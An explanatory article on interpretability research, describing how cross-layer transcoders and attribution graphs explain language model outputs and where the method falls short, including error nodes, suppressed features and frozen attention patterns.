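# The limits of interpretability tools that explain a language model through a simpler substitute

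## How a substitute model is used to explain one output

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular word. Researchers build a second, more readable model that imitates parts of the first, run it on the same text, and draw a graph of the steps that lead to the answer. The best-known version dates from March 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares the method to a microscope. Researchers hope to use it to check whether a model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it, and eventually whether the model deserves trust. Anthropic gives three caveats. Even on short, simple prompts (the text a user gives the model), the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the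 tool that don't exist in the model itself. And a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of two technical papers behind the summary, that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Both the promise and the caveats come from how researchers build the substitute. Understanding that process requires a few facts about the original model.

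### The original model

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small research model with 18 layers the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", which completes the acronym NDAG. The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) marks capitals with a separate caps-lock token, so the target is the single lower-case token "dag". The model therefore produces all three letters in one step and has to work them out in a single pass through the network.

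During that pass, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream, for each token position. It begins as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each part of each layer adds its output to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier parts. The later bookkeeping depends on this property.

Each layer normally has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head gives every earlier position a weight and copies over a transformed version of the information there, in proportion to that weight. The weights together are called the attention pattern. In the example, this is how information about the word "Digital" reaches the last position, where the answer has to appear. The MLP works within one position. It multiplies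 the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the activation of one neuron, and adds a combination of these activations back to the stream.

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is nearly impossible to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a unit that an auxiliary network has learned. It is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the start of an acronym.

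### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

Several kinds of auxiliary network produce features, and they suit different purposes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the model's activations, the numbers present at one place in the model on a given input, and rebuilds them from a small number of active features. It has far more features available than the activations have dimensions, often at least 32 times as many (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). A researcher can use an SAE to list what the model represents at that place, but the SAE doesn't show how the model computed it. To trace a feature after an MLP layer back to the features before it, the researcher still has to go through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

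A transcoder gets around the neurons by imitating the computation. Others had suggested the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the ones who worked it out, in 2024. Their transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE and differs only in its target: it receives the input of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's output. For an input $x$ it computes

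$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of feature activations, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. It also has a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, which is multiplied by the activation and added to the output. $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are constants. Training minimises the squared distance between $TC(x)$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

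Transcoders make the connection between two features simple to calculate. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed once training ends. Dunefsky and his co-authors used these contributions to trace circuits greedily. They started from a late feature, kept the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the step from each of those. They trained transcoders on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one layer of the middle-sized model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. The sample is small and comes from a single layer, but it suggests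 that transcoder features are not much less interpretable than SAE features.

Ameisen and colleagues kept the principle and changed the wiring. A per-layer transcoder deals with one MLP layer and knows nothing of the others. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

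$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer and $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds one encoder vector per feature. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are, so that weak responses vanish altogether. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

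$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

The sum runs over the layer itself and all the layers before it. A feature that reads at layer 3 thus has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the end of the model. If one strikes out every term except $\ell'=\ell$, what remains is a per-layer transcoder. (*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training CLTs, adds a constant bias term to the encoder but otherwise gives the same architecture.)

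Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\left\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the CLT's output and the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty. It multiplies each feature $i$'s activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, which gives roughly the size of what the feature writes, and applies tanh to the result. Without the length, training could lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge. The tanh function rises at first and then flattens out at 1, so the penalty barely grows when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger, and the total is close to a count of active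 features. The researcher chooses $c$, which sets how quickly the curve flattens, and $\lambda$, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Many features turn out to be meaningful to people, but this is an empirical finding, since nothing in the formula selects for it.

The extra connections are useful because they shorten explanations. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to amplify early information repeatedly to keep it from being drowned out. Per-layer transcoders have a separate feature for each round of amplification, whereas a CLT can use one feature for all of them. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals and countries, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

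CLTs are also large. The biggest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The biggest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active per token, and its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million features for an open model of 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours of computation on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

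### From the transcoder to the local replacement model

Researchers can build the replacement model by substituting a trained CLT's reconstructions for all of the original model's MLP layers. Attention works as before, and the features at every layer now take their input from a residual stream that includes the output of features in earlier layers.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's in about 50 per cent of cases, using the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80 per cent, but even allowing for this, the two models are far from equivalent. One cause of the mismatch is that small errors compound. The CLT learned from the original model's residual streams, but in the replacement model it receives slightly wrong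 ones, makes slightly larger errors on them, and passes these on to the next layer.

A transcoder can look accurate layer by layer and still be a poor substitute for the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for how closely the transcoder matches MLP outputs and "replacement" for how closely the whole substitute behaves like the original model.

A graph drawn from a model that gives the wrong answer half the time would be of little use for explaining the right one. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns. They also record its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each part reads from it. In the substitute they hold both fixed at the recorded values. Then they work out,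 for every layer and token position, the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction,

$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell},$$

and add it back as a constant. Since $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} + \mathbf{e}^{\ell}$ is $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, each layer passes exactly the right numbers to the next, and the final output equals the original's. On a different prompt the recorded patterns and errors would be the wrong ones, and researchers have to start again.

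### Building the attribution graph

Freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation also lets a researcher calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to each later one. An attention head sets the attention pattern, which is a nonlinear function of the residual stream, and it transforms and copies information, which is a linear operation. With the pattern and the normalisation fixed and the MLP layers removed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at each feature. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants.

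The attribution graph records these contributions. It has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, feature nodes for features active at a particular position, and output nodes for candidate next tokens. Error nodes stand for the constants $\mathbf{e}^{\ell}$, which feed into later nodes but have no explained inputs themselves. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

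$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The source's activation is $a_s$, and its decoder vectors are what it writes at each layer $\ell$, from its own layer $\ell_s$ up to the one before the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ describes how what the source writes at each layer travels to the target's layer and position, either directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The target's encoder vector then picks out the part to which the target responds. This extends the dot product in Dunefsky's method to include attention and a source that writes to many layers.

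The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value before the threshold is applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "Digital" has activation 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes an initial D has strength 0.5. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If all the other edges into the second feature add up to 1, its pre-activation is 3, and two thirds of that comes from "Digital". Hanna and his co-authors point out that one backward pass through the model, the same operation that training uses to compute gradients, gives all the edges into one node. The computation needed to build a graph therefore grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt.

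Even a short prompt can give rise to millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Each edge is now a share of its target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and adding up all the paths between two nodes gives the influence of one on the other. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of shares, the matrix of influences is

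$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix; $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest until they account for about 80 per cent of the total. It then does the same for the edges among the nodes that remain, with a limit of about 98 per cent. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say openly that they picked the limits by hand, as a balance between completeness and legibility.

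Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the graph's nodes that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. On one prompt from patent-office text, the two kinds of transcoder had similar completeness scores, 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The per-layer replacement score is presumably lower because that graph has longer chains, with more points where error nodes can contribute.

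When researchers score a pruned graph, they count everything they removed as error, so pruning a graph to make it easier to read lowers its completeness score. For a second acronym prompt, a limit of 95 per cent left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default limit of 80 per cent left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a limit of 70 per cent left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

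### Labels, supernodes and the path to "DAG"

Up to this point the procedure is automatic and the nodes have no labels. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages in a large body of text that activate it most, and at the output tokens it makes more or less probable. Features in early layers often respond to a single word and are easy to label. Late-layer features that promote a particular token are also easy, and Ameisen and colleagues label these "say X". Middle-layer features are more abstract, and labeling them may also require looking at which other features they connect to. The team sometimes started from labels that a language model had proposed, but generally found human labels more reliable.

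In the acronym graph, three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merge them into a supernode, a group of features treated as one unit because they play a similar role on the prompt. They group features by hand because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed. The supernode for "say D_" (a D followed by anything) has six features, while the one for "say _A" has only one.

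The resulting diagram has three main paths. The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" are active at the positions of those words. Attention heads carry information from each of these positions to the last one, where it activates features that promote that word's first letter in its place in the acronym. "Say D_" and "say _A" then lead towards "say DA_", and the paths from all three words meet in a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit of the target token. The "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features are in layer 13 and beyond, so the network assembles the acronym late.

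Each word also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads, not through other features. Features for being inside an acronym and for an acronym that begins with N add support for the output. Without features like these, it would be hard to explain why the model starts with D when the first word of the name is "National". That word has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed. To check the graph, they reversed the activity of the word features in the original model. The letter features responded as expected, and "say DA_" was affected by both "Digital" and "Analytics".

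Other groups can now draw such graphs themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library and a web interface, and described the graphs as revealing a model's steps "(partially)". At first the library supported only two small open models, of about 1 and 2 billion parameters. By November 2025, when Hanna and colleagues described it in a paper, it supported models of up to 14 billion, and its download page on PyPI, *circuit-tracer*, lists transcoders for open models of up to 27 billion. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to rhyming couplets and other tasks in the Qwen-3 family, describes open-source circuit work above 8 billion parameters as still rare, and attributes this to the lack of public transcoders. The basic method has changed little, although Neuronpedia, which hosts the web interface, now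 also supports an extension by OpenMOSS that replaces attention as well as the MLP layers.

### What the graph describes

The acronym diagram covers one run on one prompt. In a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" for this reason. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show the model's general method for addition. To find that method, researchers have to compare graphs for many related prompts.

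A more serious limitation is that the graph describes what the local replacement model did with the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which may differ from what the 18-layer model did. The two models produce the same output, but this is guaranteed by construction and is not evidence that they work alike. The error term is defined as whatever the features got wrong, so features and errors together reproduce the original's answer with any transcoder, however poor. If none of a transcoder's features ever activated, the error nodes would carry the whole of every MLP output. The substitute would still produce "DAG" with exactly the original probability, but the graph would explain almost nothing. Agreement with the original therefore measures the substitute's quality only when the error terms are left out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that CLTs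 agree with the original's top prediction about 50 per cent of the time without these corrections, and match the original exactly on the prompt under study with them.

Even a substitute with small errors may compute its result by different steps from the original model. The degree to which the steps match is called mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve fitted to a complicated one at a chosen point. The two curves match at that point but diverge farther from it. Similarly, the substitute matches the original on the unaltered prompt, and differences in mechanism appear only when something changes. To test faithfulness, researchers run perturbation experiments like the one on the acronym. They change a feature's activity inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey and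 colleagues, in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, treat a graph as a set of hypotheses about the underlying model. When an experiment supports a hypothesis, they take the mechanism to be real, though possibly incomplete.

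## What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph can leave out the most important step in a model's computation, even if every edge it shows is correct, for three reasons. First, features reconstruct MLP outputs imperfectly, and whatever they miss goes into error nodes. Second, the graph shows only active features, so it leaves out those that matter because something switched them off. Third, researchers freeze the attention patterns, so the graph shows which information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Only the reconstruction errors lower a graph's scores, so a high score doesn't rule out the other two omissions.

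### What the features fail to reconstruct

Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher who follows a path back to one has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained computation behind these nodes the "dark matter" of the model's mechanisms. They attribute it partly to the size of the dictionary, the set of features a transcoder has learned. Even tens of millions of features don't cover every concept a model may represent.

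The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the largest one for the 18-layer model (21.7 against 11.5 per cent), although it had three times as many features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of text rather than 3 billion. Within each model, larger dictionaries reduced the error, while the number of active features stayed roughly the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the errors to shrink as models become more capable.

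If these percentages compare squared lengths, as such measures usually do, the missing part of a typical MLP output is about a third as long as the output itself in the 18-layer model (√0.115 ≈ 0.34) and nearly half as long in Haiku (√0.217 ≈ 0.47).

A large error can have little effect on the answer, so it doesn't follow that a third or a half of the relevant computation is missing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, provides evidence of this from a cruder substitute, which keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, this gave a reconstruction error above 100 per cent, which is worse than always predicting the average output. With a single trained linear correction, the substitute matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did,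 although its reconstruction error remained much higher than theirs. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without bringing the probabilities any closer.

Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's probabilities, whereas transcoders normally learn only to match MLP outputs. Still, a lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary captures more of the computation behind an answer.

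An average over typical text is also a poor guide to any one prompt. In one case that Ameisen and colleagues describe, a user asks for malicious software in deliberately garbled writing, and the model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. To explain the refusal, a researcher would want to trace these features back to the words that gave the request away, but almost all the nodes on those words are error nodes. This did not surprise the team, because the prompt is very different from the transcoder's training text. But people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strangely on purpose, so the method is likely to do badly on the prompts where it would be most useful to see why the model refused or complied.

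### Two scores for the same graph

The completeness score and the replacement score both measure how much influence comes from error nodes, but they treat a partly explained path differently. Let $I_t$ be the influence of node $t$ on the output, with the output itself counted as 1, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

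where the sum covers the nodes that have inputs, which are the features and the outputs. The replacement score is simply the total influence of the embedding nodes.

A graph with a single feature is enough to show the difference. Suppose the output draws 0.8 of its input from feature F and 0.2 from an error node, while F draws 0.7 of its input from a token in the prompt and 0.3 from another error node. Only one path leads from the token to the output. Its strength is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and this is the replacement score. The remaining 0.44 starts at error nodes: 0.2 reaches the output directly, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 reaches it through F. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.8, which gives

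$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.36}{1.8} \approx 0.76.$$

The completeness score gives what Ameisen and colleagues call "partial credit". It counts the edge from F to the output in full, even though nearly a third of F's input is unexplained. The replacement score deducts the unexplained part.

The gap between the completeness score and the replacement score grows with the length of the chain. Suppose every node in a chain gets a share $c$ of its input from the node before it and the rest from errors. The completeness score is $c$ for a chain of any length, but the replacement score after $k$ steps is $c^k$. With $c = 0.8$, the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and about 0.33 after five.

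This fits the results for the patent-office prompt in the original paper, where the CLT and the per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). With average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders, the formula predicts replacement scores of 0.60 and 0.40. Those lengths come from a different prompt, the analogy between capitals and countries, so the close match may be partly luck, but longer paths alone could produce a difference of about this size. Per-layer transcoders also have a related problem, which the team calls "chain-breaking". If several features amplify the same information in turn and the dictionary lacks one of them, the researcher can't trace the path any further back. A CLT's paths have fewer links where this can happen.

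The team also averaged the scores over 260 short passages of ordinary text. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding features brought large but diminishing improvements. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports a similar gap between completeness and replacement scores. It describes a procedure that groups features into supernodes with little human help. On two circuits about capital cities, the resulting subgraphs averaged 0.83 for completeness but 0.53 for replacement, which means that nearly half of the influence on the answer did not trace back to the words of the prompt.

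A replacement score is hard to interpret without knowing how many units were active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph built from all of a model's neurons scores 1.0, because it needs no error nodes, but would be far too large to read. The study also computed replacement scores on 30 prompts, comparing substitutes at matched numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units per token, transcoders from the public Gemma Scope collection scored higher than the most active neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features per token did not. The neurons had done better on next-token probabilities, so the ranking of substitutes depends on the measure used.

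Both scores also use the absolute values of the edge weights, so an error node that works against the model's answer counts as much as one that supports it. If a graph has a replacement score of 0.6, the other 0.4 might contain a second route to the same answer, a route to a different answer, or a mixture of effects that largely cancel out.

Pruning leaves out still more, and the diagrams in the papers are even smaller than the pruned graphs because researchers draw only the most noteworthy parts. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a mathematics problem. These omissions would lower the scores. This is a sensible reason, but it means that no one has measured how much of the computation the published diagrams cover.

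### Features that are switched off

An edge's weight is a multiple of the source feature's activation, so an inactive feature has no influence on the output by this measure, and researchers normally leave it out of the graph. This usually helps, because it reduces tens of millions of features to the few hundred active at a given token. But it assumes that only active features play a part in the answer.

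Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit for which this assumption fails. Some features in the circuit make the model more likely to reply that it can't answer. Features for familiar people and things, or for questions with known answers, suppress these "can't answer" features, so the model answers. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off.

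Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wording of a question raises a "can't answer" feature by 3 and a Michael Jordan feature lowers it by 4. The total is −1, which is below the threshold, so the "can't answer" feature stays at zero. Without the Michael Jordan feature, the total would have been 3, and the model might have declined to answer. The suppression is essential to the explanation, but the default graph contains neither the "can't answer" feature nor the −4 edge into it.

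A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. It is hard to know which one to add, since nearly all the features in the dictionary are inactive on any given prompt and almost none would have made a difference. Ameisen and colleagues solved this with contrastive prompts. They compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't know, and looked at the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This comparison identifies the "can't answer" features, which are active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy to be important in much future work on circuits.

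Contrastive prompts work only if the researcher varies the right thing. A pair of prompts that differ in how famous a name is won't reveal a feature kept inactive by the question's tone or the user's identity. One original benefit of attribution graphs, that researchers could explore them without a hypothesis, is largely lost here. The team suggests a more automatic search, which was only a proposal in the March 2025 paper. Researchers would switch off active features one at a time and note which inactive ones become active.

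One might hope to find suppression in the connections between features without using any particular prompt. For two features $i$ and $j$, the team defines a virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the fixed part of the connection that runs directly along the residual stream. A large negative value would suggest that $i$ suppresses $j$. The trouble is that with millions of features, almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active on the same text. These accidental connections are known as interference. To remove them, the team rescales each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

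$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. This filter makes many connections easier to interpret, but it fails when one feature suppresses another. If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from activating, $a_i a_j$ is always zero, so the filter removes the connection along with the accidental ones.

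### Why the model attended where it did

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the position receiving information and a key from the stream at each position that could supply it. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions, and the head converts these scores into the attention pattern, which determines where the head attends. Researchers call this computation the QK circuit. The OV circuit, for output and value, then copies the information. An attribution graph includes what the OV circuit copies but treats the attention pattern as a constant, so it leaves out the QK circuit.

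This omission did little harm in the "DAG" example, apart from leaving the role of the word "National" unexplained. For other prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that it makes their graphs "essentially useless". Their simplest example is a short text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Earlier research on much smaller models had found the likely mechanism, an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, attends to the word after it, and copies that word. The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the answer itself. It shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the more interesting step, that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The team concedes that this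 could count as a step backwards, because older methods could explain such cases.

What is missing is harder to guess in the second example than in the induction example. The model is given a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", together with a direct path from the letter B. The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. When the researchers looked further by hand, they found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and experiments confirmed that these features were important to the answer. They suspected that attention heads locate these "correct answer" features and then retrieve the option's letter, but they couldn't see this in the graph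 because the attention patterns were frozen.

Neither score reflects this omission. A path from the word "Sally" to the answer "Sally" counts as explained under both measures because it starts at an embedding node and can reach the output without passing through an error node. The original perturbation experiments would not have revealed the omission either, because the team kept the attention patterns fixed in those as well.

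Many researchers still freeze the attention patterns. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does this in its transcoder circuits, and so does *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that takes both images and text. The second paper describes the result as a "complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones, which is correct only if one takes the attention patterns as given.

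### Query-key attributions

Four months after the original paper, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill in much of what was missing. It relies on the fact that an attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions. For one head, with $\mathbf{x}_q$ the residual stream at the query position and $\mathbf{x}_k$ the one at the key position,

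$$s(q,k) = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE trained on the residual stream describes each of the two vectors as a sum of active features, a constant $\mathbf{b}$ and an error:

$$\mathbf{x}_q = \sum_i a_i^{q}\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}_q, \qquad \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_j a_j^{k}\,\mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}_k.$$

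Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, and $a_i^{q}$ is its activation at the query position. Multiplying out gives

$$s(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\;\mathbf{v}_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j \;+\; (\text{terms that contain } \mathbf{b},\ \mathbf{e}_q \text{ or } \mathbf{e}_k).$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. A positive term raises the head's score for that position, and a negative term lowers it. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the largest. With 100 active features on each side, there are already 10,000 terms for a single head and a single pair of positions.

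The researcher also needs to know which heads to inspect. For this purpose Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading", the part of an edge for which each head is responsible. In a graph built from transcoders this is impractical, because an edge may cover many layers and information can travel through a different combination of heads in each. If a model had 16 heads per layer, and information could either pass through one of them or skip the layer, there would be 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes between two features five layers apart. The team therefore placed SAE features on the residual stream after every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the loading of head $h$ is

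$$\alpha_h \; a_t\,\mathbf{v}_t^{T}\; W_{OV}^{h}\; a_s\,\mathbf{v}_s,$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the weight that the head's attention pattern gives to the source's position when the head collects information for the target's position, and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the matrix with which the head transforms what it copies.

The team used these tools to re-examine the Aunt Sally example. A small set of heads carries "Sally" to the end of the text. Their attention scores come from two kinds of interaction, which amount to a search for any name and a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by connecting first names with the titles that precede them. To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted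 common names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The researchers suspect that later heads take over when one head stops attending, because fewer than half as many heads were enough once they froze the attention patterns of the others.

In the multiple-choice case, the query-key attributions largely confirmed the earlier guess that certain heads tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The researchers checked this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. The attributions show why the model attended to B, but only partly explain how the "correct answer" features arise. These seem to combine features for 1945 as the year the war ended with features from the question, but the same reconstruction errors as before, represented by error nodes,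 obscure the inputs from other words.

The team also used the method to study how Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads responds when the two words fit together, as "banana" and "yellow" do, and another set responds when they don't, as with "red". The team had expected the model to recall the right colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features on "banana" that feed into the answer vary somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that would explain the different answers. The prompts differ in which heads carry the information, and the older graphs hid this by adding all heads together. When the researchers reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from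 incorrect ones. Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary, and it is unclear how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

Using SAEs on the residual stream also has a drawback. Transcoders made edges between features linear because they replaced the MLP layers. SAEs leave the original MLPs, with their nonlinear neurons, in the path between features, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt and may be hard to interpret. The team had tried two alternatives that replace or break up the attention layers instead, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The team chose SAEs because it preferred less interpretable edges to larger errors.

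Query-key attributions also explain attention scores rather than the attention pattern itself. A head converts its scores into a pattern with the softmax function, so the attention each position gets depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose there are only two positions and one has a score of 4. If the other has a score of 2, the first gets about 88 per cent of the attention, but if the other also has a score of 4, the first gets 50 per cent. A full explanation of why the model attended to "Sally" would therefore include why it didn't attend to the other words. The team can compute the terms for every position, but researchers still have to look for the important negative ones by hand. The formula also needs an extension to cover models that adjust queries and keys according to position, as many do. The team did not study how position affects induction, for instance when a text mentions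 several aunts.

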